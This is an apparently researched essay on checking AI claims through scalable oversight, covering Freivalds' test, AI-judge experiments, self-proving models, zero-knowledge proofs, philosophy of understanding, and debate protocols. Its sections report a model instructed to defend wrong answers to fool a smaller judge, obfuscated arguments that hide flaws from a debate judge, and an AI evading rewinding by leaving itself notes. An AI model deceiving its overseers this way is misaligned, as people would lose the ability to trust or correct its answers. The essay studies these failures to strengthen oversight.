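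In a worked example by Zhang and colleagues with 20 × 20 matrices, five rounds of Freivalds' test do better than one full multiplication. The judge has the same total effort and the same arithmetic tool for both methods, and the limits are 5% for accepting a false product and 10% for rejecting a true one.

| | Five Freivalds tests | One full multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible chance of accepting a false product | 3.3% | 6.2% |
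| Guaranteed chance of accepting a true product | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| Within both limits | Yes | No |

The full multiplication would catch every wrong product if the judge carried it out correctly, but no second check would catch her mistake if she made one. A single Freivalds test misses up to half of all wrong products, but a wrong product must pass all five tests to be accepted. Only five tests will work here, because with four the upper bound on false acceptance is too high, at 6.5%, and with six or more the guaranteed rate of accepting true products falls below 90%.

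This comparison depends on how hard the full multiplication is for a person. Zhang and colleagues model the judge's reliability as rising with effort and expertise and falling with how much she has to keep in mind. They assign the full multiplication a mental load of 0.20 and each small test at most 0.014. At a load of 0.10, the full multiplication would also meet both limits. Zhang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them in people.

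They cite little evidence on people checking single steps, and what they cite is discouraging. In 2020 experiments by William Saunders and colleagues, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

### Simulations with an AI as the judge

Zhang and colleagues also report conversations between two AI models, in a set-up called Prover–Verifier Deliberation. The first model answers a question and lists supporting claims that a judge could check. The second model then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest part of the exchange. The first model may defend its answer or change it. An answer counts as accepted only if the second model accepted it and the first model never changed it.

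The researchers used the 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. The table shows how often the judging model accepted wrong first answers and how often it accepted correct ones.

| Questions | Answering model | Judging model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
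| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA Diamond, acceptance was a useful signal for the Claude and GPT pairs. With the Claude pair, 93.5% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. With the GPT pair, the figures were 97.6% and 62.8%. With the Gemini pair, they were 97.3% and 90.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The Gemini pair's high figure for accepted answers is little evidence of the judging model's skill, because the answering model was right on 190 of the 198 questions.

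The same Claude pair did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, where Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judging model may have lacked the knowledge to check hard claims, and so challenged only the parts it partly understood. The GPT-5.5 and Gemini pair still accepted right answers about twice as often as wrong ones, but it accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

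In two further experiments on GPQA Diamond, the researchers told Sonnet the right answer and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, which did not know this, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs. This difference could easily arise by chance.

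None of these results tests the theorems. Haiku chose its own challenges, and nobody knows how likely each was to expose a wrong answer. It followed no evidence threshold and could accept an answer without asking anything. The fooling rates of 6% and 9% cover only two ways of instructing one model to deceive, whereas δ has to hold against every strategy. No people took part, so the runs give no estimate of c for a human judge.

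### Models trained to prove their answers

If a program does the checking, c is no longer a problem. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes self-proving models, which give an answer and then use an interactive proof to prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is correct.

Greatest common divisors provide an example of such a proof. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6. The verifier can confirm that 6 divides both. To show that no larger number does, the model can supply the equation 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left-hand side, so it must divide 6. Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers.

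Amit and colleagues give two general training methods. In the first, the model learns from records of conversations that ended with the verifier accepting. In the second, a form of reinforcement learning, the model practises against the verifier and learns from its feedback. Other researchers have trained models against weaker verifiers, mainly to make the models' solutions easier to read.

For any question, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most δ. The model fails to convince the verifier with probability at most ε, averaged over the kind of questions it will face. MIT lecture slides include an exercise to prove that the model's answers are then correct with probability at least 1 − δ − ε. If δ is 1% and ε is 4%, at least 95% of answers are correct. More usefully, the user can see which answers failed to convince the verifier. Unfamiliar questions may make such failures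 more common, but they can't raise the chance that a wrong answer passes above δ.

The method needs a verification program already known to be sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on verifiers and proof systems that people design by hand. Mathematicians knew how to prove that a number is the greatest common divisor of two others long before computers, but nobody has a comparable verification program for a legal argument or a diagnosis.

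### One AI and a sample of human judgements

Legal arguments and diagnoses depend on human judgement, which the classical theorems do not cover. Debate is one way to handle such tasks, and *How to Avoid Debate* offers another that needs only one AI. As in doubly-efficient debate, the task is a long computation that sometimes requires a person to answer a question, and the verifier, here a program, consults people as little as possible.

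No method of this kind can work for every task. If the final answer depends on every human judgement being right, the program has to check them all, so it saves no work. *How to Avoid Debate* therefore requires the computation to be robust, meaning the final answer stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human judgements change.

In the most efficient version, the AI lists every question a person would have to answer during the computation, along with the answer it claims the person would give. It sends the program a short digital fingerprint of this list, so that the AI can't change the list later. The AI then uses a standard cryptographic method to prove that the listed answers lead to the claimed result. The program picks some of the questions at random and puts them to real people.

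If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, because a robust computation still gives the correct result when ε or fewer are wrong. A sample of 2/ε questions then misses all the wrong answers with probability at most 14%, and a sample of 3/ε with probability at most 5%. With ε at 1%, 300 questions are enough for the 5% bound, whether the computation involves ten thousand human judgements or ten million.

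The conference organiser needed about 300 checks for the same reason, since a conflict might show up in only 1% of her requirements. Making 300 checks is far less work than making ten million judgements, but it is no less work than checking 100 requirements one by one. An honest debating opponent could point straight to the one conflict. A judge without an opponent has to find it by sampling, which works well only when a false claim must contain many errors.

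*How to Avoid Debate* suggests that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against people's random mistakes, but it doesn't help the organiser. If five people judge each of her 100 requirements, an AI can hide a conflict by falsifying three of the five answers about one requirement. Those three are only 0.6% of the 500 answers, so the conflict is harder to find by sampling than it was with one answer per requirement. A long proof with a single invalid step has the same weakness. *How to Avoid Debate* lists as open questions which realistic tasks are robust and how to make precise the idea that redundancy helps.

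The paper has a second method that does not need robustness. It applies when the source the computation consults, such as a database, behaves like a polynomial of low degree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points. So if the AI lies about the source anywhere, its false polynomial will differ from the true one almost everywhere, and the program can expose the lie with a single query at a random point. In Freivalds' test, too, a small error shows up in nearly all the possible checks. Any database can be extended into such a polynomial, but the program must then be able to look up values at points that match no entry in the database. Human judgement has no known structure of this kind.

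These methods work only if the AI cannot break the cryptography behind the digital fingerprint. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* removes this dependence by relying instead on the verifier's control of the computer that runs the AI. After the AI has worked out its list, the verifier saves the AI's state, asks about one entry, restores the saved state, and asks about another. The AI cannot fit its second answer to the first question because it has no memory of that question. The guarantee fails if the AI can leave notes for itself somewhere that the verifier does not restore.

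The authors tested their program on tasks built from the handwritten digits that Irving and colleagues had used for debate. Each task was to determine whether most of a large number of partial views of an image looked like a given digit to a small neural network, which stood in for the human. As the number of views grew from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. The tasks were extremely robust, since typically about 30% of the network's answers had to change before the result did. The authors had picked images for which this share was large. They acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated these majorities without any AI, by sampling about as many views as it made queries.

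### Free conversation supplies no value for q

All of these methods start with a description of what would make the claim true. Freivalds' judge has the matrices, the organiser has her list of requirements, and the verifier in *How to Avoid Debate* has the full procedure that would produce the answer. The paper leaves open how to check an AI on a task that nobody knows how to do. Someone questioning an AI about an unfamiliar argument usually has no description of what would make the claim true. She asks about whatever looks doubtful and the AI replies, but nobody knows how likely a false argument was to fail at that point, so she has no value for q and can't use the formula to add up evidence.

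Zhang and colleagues accept this objection. They say that their theorems take q, a and c as given and provide no way to obtain them from free conversation. They also exclude tasks without a settled standard of truth, such as creative work and contested judgements. Some other methods estimate error rates from past cases with known answers, but a strategic AI's error rate need not match those averages.

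Their partial answer is to mix free questions with measured ones. In each round, the judge uses a reference check with a probability λ fixed in advance, and otherwise asks whatever she likes. If the reference check catches a false claim with probability at least ρ, then

q = 1 − λρ

The AI sees only the question and can't tell whether it is a reference check, so it can't save its careful answers for those checks. The judge can follow her suspicions without losing the guarantee.

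The formula, however, counts the free questions as catching nothing, because nobody knows what they would catch. If the organiser draws a random requirement in only one round out of five, the number of passed checks she needs rises from 332 to 1,663. Her own questions might well uncover a conflict much sooner, and that would be enough to reject the schedule. But if they uncover nothing, all the evidence for accepting the schedule comes from the random draws.

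The judge's reliability, c, may be harder to establish than q. It has to hold even when the AI gives accurate answers but presents them so that the judge is more likely to misread them. An average success rate across many judges and tasks would not show this. Zhang and colleagues propose a study in which people review the same claims in one of three ways: checking the whole claim at once, making small checks on evidence they already have, or making the same small checks on evidence that the AI supplies on request. Comparing the last two would show whether the conversation itself adds anything. In the matrix example, the conversation is unnecessary because the judge can run Freivalds' test on C without asking the AI any questions.

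## The view that surviving questions falls short of understanding

Several philosophers and mathematicians argue that an explanation can survive any number of questions and still leave the judge knowing that a result is correct without understanding why. A judge may accept a matrix product after six rounds of Freivalds' test without having worked out a single entry. Her reason for believing the product comes from how the test works, and it would be the same for any other matrices. This matters little here, because few people want to know why a particular entry is 50. With the proof of the Erdős conjecture, however, experts who knew that the method succeeded still had to work out why.

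### What understanding adds to knowing

Understanding seems harder to pass on than knowledge. A traveller who hears from a guard that the next train arrives at 4:15 knows when it arrives. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a teacher who explains how Type II diabetes works. Her students may believe everything she tells them and still not grasp how the parts of the explanation fit together.

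The philosopher Alison Hills explains the difference by treating understanding as a set of abilities. Someone might accept on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but only dimly grasp how the second claim supports the first. That person lacks what Hills calls cognitive control over the connection. Someone with cognitive control can follow an explanation and put it in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reason, give the reason for the conclusion, and do the same in similar cases. Stephen Grimm emphasises a further ability, anticipating how a change in one part of a structure would affect the others.

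The proof that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42, from the equation 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6, is short enough to illustrate all of these. A judge who follows it might say in her own words that adding and subtracting multiples of 7 gives only multiples of 7, so it can never give 6, and that the same is true of any larger number. Given 21 and 35, she could find 2 × 21 − 35 = 7 and conclude that their greatest common divisor is 7. She could also explain that if the equation came to 12, as 6 × 30 − 4 × 42 does, the argument would not rule out 12, and she would have to check separately that 12 does not divide 30. Someone who has only watched a program accept the proof may be unable to do any of this.

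Philosophers disagree about how special these abilities are. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues that they are the same kind as those in ordinary knowledge. Grimm thinks that people can sometimes pass on understanding just by telling. If you ask why I am late and I answer "traffic", you understand at once, because you already know what traffic does to journeys. On this view, an AI's answers can give a judge understanding if she has the background to use them. A judge who needs an AI's help because the subject is beyond her often lacks that background, so the answers are less likely to give her understanding than to give it to someone who works in the field.

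Understanding and certification also differ in what can undermine them. Finn Dellsén argues that someone who correctly grasps how an engine works still understands it after getting misleading evidence that her informant was unreliable. A certificate is more fragile, because a judge who learns that false claims pass her checks more often than she assumed loses her grounds for accepting the claim, even if it is true.

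### Near-certainty with no reason why

Zero-knowledge proofs are the extreme case of the separation between surviving questions and understanding. *Zero-knowledge Proofs* (Tselekounis, 2012) describes one for the claim that two networks have the same pattern of connections.

Suppose an AI has two charts showing who knows whom in a group of 20 people. Lines join the people who know each other. One chart labels them with names and the other with numbers, and the AI claims that the two charts show the same pattern. The obvious way to prove this would be to list which number goes with which name. The AI can convince a judge without giving her the list, by repeating three steps:

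1. The AI copies the named chart, replaces the names with the letters A to T in a random order, and gives the judge the copy.
2. The judge tosses a coin. On heads she asks how the letters match the names, and on tails how they match the numbers.
3. The AI gives the matching she asked for, and she checks that every line agrees.

If the charts have the same pattern, the AI can answer either request. If the patterns differ, no copy can match both charts, so the AI has at least a 1/2 chance of failing each round. Tselekounis repeats the steps once for each of the network's 20 points, with a fresh copy each time. A false claim has less than a one in a million chance of surviving all 20 rounds.

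The judge still doesn't know which number goes with which name. In each round she saw only a scrambled version of a chart she already had. She could have produced the same records without the AI, by tossing the coin first and then scrambling whichever chart it picked. According to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, an answer adds no knowledge if the person receiving it could have computed it without help. The AI never gives her both matchings for the same copy, because she could combine them to work out which number goes with which name. The records convince her because she knows she tossed each coin after the AI handed over the copy, but they wouldn't convince a sceptic, who could suspect her of making them up.

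Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson show in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. This covers any theorem with a written proof that a computer can check in a reasonable time. Scientific American's *The most unhelpful possible way to prove something* considers someone using such a protocol for the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians could become as certain as they liked that the hypothesis was true, but they would be "incensed" because the protocol would conceal the understanding a proof normally conveys.

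In these protocols, a judge can become as confident as she likes that a claim is true while understanding nothing about why it is true, so we can't infer understanding from confidence. The protocols don't show that questioning an AI leaves judges ignorant, because cryptographers design them to hide the reasons, whereas an AI that answers questions usually gives many.

### Popper on theories that survive their tests

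The questions people ask an AI seldom have error rates as clear as those of the coin toss. They are more like the tests scientists devise for a theory. Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that no number of passed tests can prove a universal theory, because the next observation might contradict it. He also denied that passing tests makes a theory probable. He called a theory that passes severe tests "corroborated", meaning that it has so far withstood serious attempts to refute it.

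For Popper, a test is severe if the result that the theory predicts would otherwise be unlikely. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he offered this ratio as one measure:

severity = P(e | h, b) / P(e | b)

In this formula, h is the theory, e is the predicted result, and b is the background knowledge that scientists take for granted during the test. The top of the fraction is the probability of the result if the theory is true, and the bottom is its probability on background knowledge alone. If a theory guarantees a result that otherwise had one chance in ten, the severity is 10, but it is only about 1.1 if the result had nine chances in ten anyway. Popper's favourite example was Einstein's prediction of how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight. The predicted angle was twice the one calculated from Newtonian physics, so the measurements made during the eclipse of 1919 could easily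 have contradicted Einstein's prediction.

The evidence rule that Zhang and colleagues propose works similarly, since a passed check counts for more if false claims seldom pass it. But a judge needs background knowledge to recognize such checks. Suppose she asks an AI whether a lemma in its proof also holds for negative numbers, and it says yes and gives a short reason. A specialist may know that a false version of the lemma would almost certainly fail for negative numbers, but a layperson can't tell whether her question is a hard test or one that any version of the lemma would pass. Popper required a sincere attempt at refutation, but she can sincerely try to refute the proof and still choose easy tests, in which case thirty good answers may corroborate it very little.

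A person questioning an AI also has a problem that physicists measuring the bending of starlight in 1919 did not have. An AI trained on people's approval may offer an explanation that fits the questions they tend to ask, whereas the path of starlight did not depend on what astronomers wanted to find.

In another respect, Popper's argument is too pessimistic for the judge's case. It applies to universal theories, which make claims about an unlimited number of instances. A conference schedule has a fixed number of requirements, and a proof a fixed number of steps, so a judge with enough time could check them all. She could also limit her errors by checking a sample, if she knew how often false claims pass. Popper's limit applies in full to explanations that depend on general claims about the world, such as a diagnosis based on a theory of how a disease progresses.

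The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that corroboration, as Popper defines it, only measures a theory's past performance, and so gives no reason to rely on the theory for predictions. Popper replied that it is rational to act on the best-tested theory because there is no better choice. That reply is less useful to a judge who can also reject the AI's explanation or wait for an expert.

Popper was writing about truth, not understanding, but to know which questions are severe, a judge has to know what would be different if some part of the explanation were false. That ability is part of understanding, so a judge who lacks it is also worse at testing.

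### Proofs that nobody can read through

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Their argument reduced the problem to well over a thousand configurations, which took a computer more than a thousand hours to check. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had until then expected proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person could read them through and verify them. Nobody could do that with the computer's part. Tymoczko concluded that belief in the theorem depends partly on evidence that the machine and its program worked properly, much as belief in an experimental result depends on the apparatus.

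Tymoczko compared this to a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. The others can follow Simon's early proofs. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long or too difficult for them, and in time they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form. The grounds for trust differ, because people have good evidence that computers run their programs reliably.

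A language model that writes a proof in ordinary English is closer to Simon than to the computer of 1976, because nobody can tell from its internal workings that its arguments will be valid. Checking a proof by computer in Lean removes that problem for the text it covers, but a reader may not understand the proof any better.

Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveyability lets people check whether they have a proof but is not part of what makes something a proof. If Teller is right, a very long AI argument may still be a proof, but people would have to check it by other means, and the question becomes how good those means are.

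In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston writes that the controversy had little to do with doubt. He thought people mostly accepted that the theorem was true and the proof correct, but wanted a proof that a human could understand. He compares them to new computer users who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't want a list of answers. For Thurston, mathematicians succeed by enabling people to think more clearly about mathematics, rather than by filling a quota of theorems.

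He had a personal stake in the matter. According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), he was responding to a paper by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that criticised speculative mathematics. They had complained that he never fully published the proof of one of his major results. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn warned him against generalising from his own experience. They argued that a mathematician of his extraordinary power might get all the understanding he needed from informal hints, but that others need the details.

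Thurston wrote that experts quickly came to believe that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was basically correct because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The proof Wiles announced in 1993 had a serious gap, which he closed the following year with the help of Richard Taylor. The experts had understood a great deal about the proof while it was still incomplete. So understanding the idea of an argument does not certify that the argument is correct either, and a judge who wants both understanding and certification has to do the work for each.

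Thurston's essay also gives a reason to expect questioning to produce some understanding. Within a subfield, he writes, one mathematician can often explain a new result to another in minutes, while the written version takes 15 or 20 pages and hours or days to read. Conversation is faster partly because it runs both ways, so the two can focus on whatever needs the most attention. The method fails outside the subfield. Most of the audience at an average colloquium gets little from the talk, and many may be lost within five minutes. A judge in an unfamiliar field is like that audience, except that she can ask an AI to start again as often as she likes.

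### The feeling of understanding

Philosophers of science have long distrusted people's own sense of whether they understand something, which is what a judge would rely on if she asked herself. Carl Hempel warned that a poor explanation can resolve someone's puzzlement and feel satisfying, and Henk de Regt argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, also argues that understanding is not transparent, so a person can be mistaken about whether she has it.

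In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured how far people overestimate their own understanding. In their first study, 16 graduate students at Yale rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, including zips, flush toilets and helicopters. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these worked and rated themselves again. Next they answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and gave another rating. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain.

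Rozenblit and Keil repeated the result with other groups of students. They found a far weaker effect for facts, procedures and stories, so general overconfidence does not fully explain the effect. Their participants were judging what they already knew, not a fluent explanation they had just been given, so the studies do not measure the effect of fluency. They do show that trying to restate a mechanism exposes gaps that introspection misses. Some proposals for overseeing AI would make such a test a condition of acceptance.

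Experiments with language models come closer to the judge's situation. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether factual claims were true. Those who read a language model's explanations were about as accurate as those who used search results, and faster, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing them explanations both for and against each claim reduced this problem, but they still did not clearly outperform people with search results. The experiment scored verdicts and did not test understanding directly, but readers who had grasped how each explanation supported its conclusion should have caught more of the bad ones.

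*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, reviews studies of people making decisions with AI advice. Explanations rarely helped a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful in this setting only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues report results that fit this argument in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. How much they relied on its wrong answers depended on the difficulty of the task and of the explanation. Explanations reduced this reliance when they made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze.

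These results favour checkable explanations over merely plausible ones, but a checkable explanation doesn't necessarily teach anything. For example, anyone can confirm a route drawn through a maze in seconds, but doing so doesn't make them better at solving the next maze.

In a more recent experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. All of them then took a quiz, without AI, on reading and debugging such code and explaining the ideas behind it. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and those who had worked without it scored 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. Those who had used it to ask about concepts did better than those who had handed over the coding, but they chose their own approach,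 so the more curious or more able programmers may have asked more questions. Both groups produced code that passed its tests, but passing was a poor guide to who understood the code.

In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2025), Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and let them use AI. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four points. The study measured how well people judge their performance, not how well they understand an answer. Still, someone who cannot tell which of her AI-assisted answers are right is unlikely to notice which ones she has understood.

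### When a certificate is enough

People depend on things they do not understand. A driver trusts the fuel gauge without knowing how it works, and a patient takes a drug on a doctor's advice. Professional chicken-sexers can reliably tell male chicks from female ones, even if they cannot say how. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that modern science could not exist without such dependence. He cites a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out the whole experiment or vouched for every part of it. If knowledge required each person to grasp all the evidence, nobody would know the result. On this view, requiring a judge to understand an AI's explanation holds AI to a standard that human experts do not meet.

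The comparison is fair if the AI's reliability has similar support. Drivers can check the gauge against the amount of fuel they put in, and farmers find out within weeks whether the chicken-sexer was right. Hardwig's physicists could check one another's parts of the work, and each had a reputation to lose. A judge who has only the AI's answers lacks such support unless her checks have known error rates. If they do, she may be in a better position than the patient.

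A certificate is also the better tool if the judge only wants to know whether a fixed claim is true. A feeling of understanding may mislead her, and even Wiles's first readers, who had real understanding, missed the gap in his proof. Requiring understanding would also lead her to reject many true claims. If she accepted only proofs she could survey and understand, she would have had to reject the four-colour theorem.

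Understanding matters more when someone has to do more with an explanation than accept it. If the conference organiser is about to print the programme, she needs to know only that no speaker is double-booked. If a speaker cancels the next morning, the organiser has to move sessions, and it helps to know that the keynote is at 10:00 because the keynote speaker has a flight at noon. The certificate covered the old schedule and doesn't show how to repair it. A mathematician who hopes to use a new method on another problem is in a similar position, and so is a lawyer who must decide whether a contract clause still works after the law has changed.

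Understanding also matters when a person has to answer for a decision. Hills and others argue that it seems odd to defer to someone else about whether eating meat is wrong, because people want to see the reasons for themselves on moral questions. Philosophers dispute how far this goes, but an official who refuses someone a benefit faces a more practical version of the problem. If she knows only that the AI's recommendation passed its checks, she can tell the applicant how often such recommendations are wrong, but she cannot explain why this one is right or what would have changed it.

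## Whether an equally able opponent can find a hidden flaw

A debate exposes a false claim only if the honest debater can find a false step to attack. The 2018 theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always work out which half of an argument contains the error. People and trained models lack that power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people debated physics questions under the improved rules, dishonest debaters could often build obfuscated arguments, in which even they could not easily find the fatal error. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for the problem.

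### How a debater hides a flaw from everyone

Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement, F. She picks another statement, A, that is about as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. One of these claims must be wrong. The first is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, because F is false. But nobody knows whether A is true, so neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, can tell which claim is wrong, and Bob does not know which one to attack.

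She can defend each claim in the same way. To defend A, she picks a new statement, B, and claims that B implies A, and that this implication itself implies A. (In logic, an implication is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false.) If she does the same for the other claim, she has four statements. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, and 1,023 of them are true. A judge who checks one at random will find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time.

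The method also works in ordinary language. The debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if her answer is wrong. The sub-claim must be substantial enough to support her answer and should sound like something an honest debater would say. After many repetitions, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they were studying. In their written examples, nobody could tell at the early branches which half contained the mistake, and the only obvious way to find it was to check every point in the argument.

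The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find these flaws. It was also unclear how much the tactic helped in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater could already be ambiguous or steer attention away from weak points. The experiments therefore suggest that people who set out to hide a flaw this way could do it in one kind of problem, but they do not show how often it would work.

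### What the judge sees

Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step, so a judge who distrusts all such arguments will distrust some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew less than half of each of two honest arguments about their physics questions, and each diagram already had around 30 points. At the ends of the branches, the two debaters' probabilities differed by at most four percentage points, so to favour the honest debater the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single point. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask of anyone.

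The judge hears the same two claims whether the argument is honest or obfuscated. One debater presents a long argument and says an error is unlikely enough for the judge to trust it. The other says the argument probably contains an error but cannot say where. If the judge checks a few steps, she will find no errors in an honest argument and almost certainly none in an obfuscated one.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is easy to show composite (a product of smaller whole numbers) but that nobody has factored. A test can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, then by Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Similar tests work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits.

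The honest debater runs such a test on RSA-2048 and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors below some number X and none above it, and chooses X so that both claims look equally doubtful. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. If she could reliably tell which, she could repeat the process on smaller and smaller ranges until she found a factor, but nobody knows a practical way to find one. So she can only say that her opponent's argument must contain an error somewhere, and her opponent can say the same about her proof.

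Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would work. The honest debater could explain to the judge that mistakes in her short proof would be easy to find, while factors of a huge number are hard to find. The judge could then count her opponent's failure to find a mistake in her favour without counting her failure to find a factor in his. Barnes and Christiano saw no such difference between the honest and dishonest arguments about physics. A reader commenting on the report suggested that the debaters argue about whether an argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert might have good reason to suspect an argument but be unable to justify the suspicion to the judge.

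If this is right, debate cannot do what the 2018 theorem suggested it could. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own computing power. If an argument is short enough to check in full, the debaters could write it all out and have a model trained to imitate a human checker look for flaws.

### Knowledge that nobody can argue for

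Hidden flaws let debaters defend false claims. Conversely, an honest debater may know that a claim is true but have no argument for it that the judge could follow. Debate tests step-by-step reasoning. Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that this is one of broadly two ways to know things, the other being learning patterns from data.

An experienced physicist may choose one approach to a problem because, after many similar problems, it feels cleaner than the alternatives. She may be right to be 90% confident in the result. But an argument that justified the same confidence and let a layperson check every step might take far too long to write. It would also differ from the argument that convinced her, so her experience might not help her notice an error in it, in which case she could not vouch for it herself.

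An AI could have a lot of this kind of knowledge. Suppose a model has learned from a million scans to recognise a disease early, and it diagnoses a patient with it. Its opponent argues that the patient is healthy because none of the textbook signs are present. The first model may be right, but its real reason is that the scan resembles thousands of earlier ones, and it cannot break that resemblance down into points for the judge to check, so the judge will probably side with the opponent.

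The model's record on past patients would be evidence for its verdict, but that evidence comes from outside the debate, and it does not limit the errors of an AI that can choose when to deceive. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument short or robust enough to verify. For those decisions, people would need some way to trust what a model has learned from its data, and a debate about the individual case does not provide one.

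### Prover-estimator debate

Researchers have since tried to remove the need to find the flaw. A code reviewer may be confident that a thousand-line function contains a bug without being able to find it. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) proposed a debate in which the opponent only has to express this kind of uncertainty, in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give the current version of the theory in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

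Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. The debate then repeats these steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. He gives them jointly, so he can say, for example, that exactly one is false but that it could be any of them.
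3. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim.

Alice earns a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's opening estimate. In each round after that, she bets on whether Bob's earlier probability for the current claim was too high or too low. If his new probabilities imply a different value in the direction she predicted, she gains. If they imply a change in the other direction, she loses the same amount. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

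Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor her opponent Bob knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one sub-claim is false, with all ten equally likely to be the false one. Each sub-claim is then 90% likely to be true, which is consistent with his estimate for the main claim. If Alice picks a sub-claim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the sub-claim is true and loses 0.9 in the other case, so on average she gains nothing. To gain on average, she would need some information about where the flaw is, which she doesn't have in an obfuscated argument.

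Bob's probabilities can therefore be wrong, as long as Alice can't distinguish them from the truth. This means that no test within her abilities can tell the true answers from answers drawn at random according to his probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can achieve this on average without far more computing power than Alice has.

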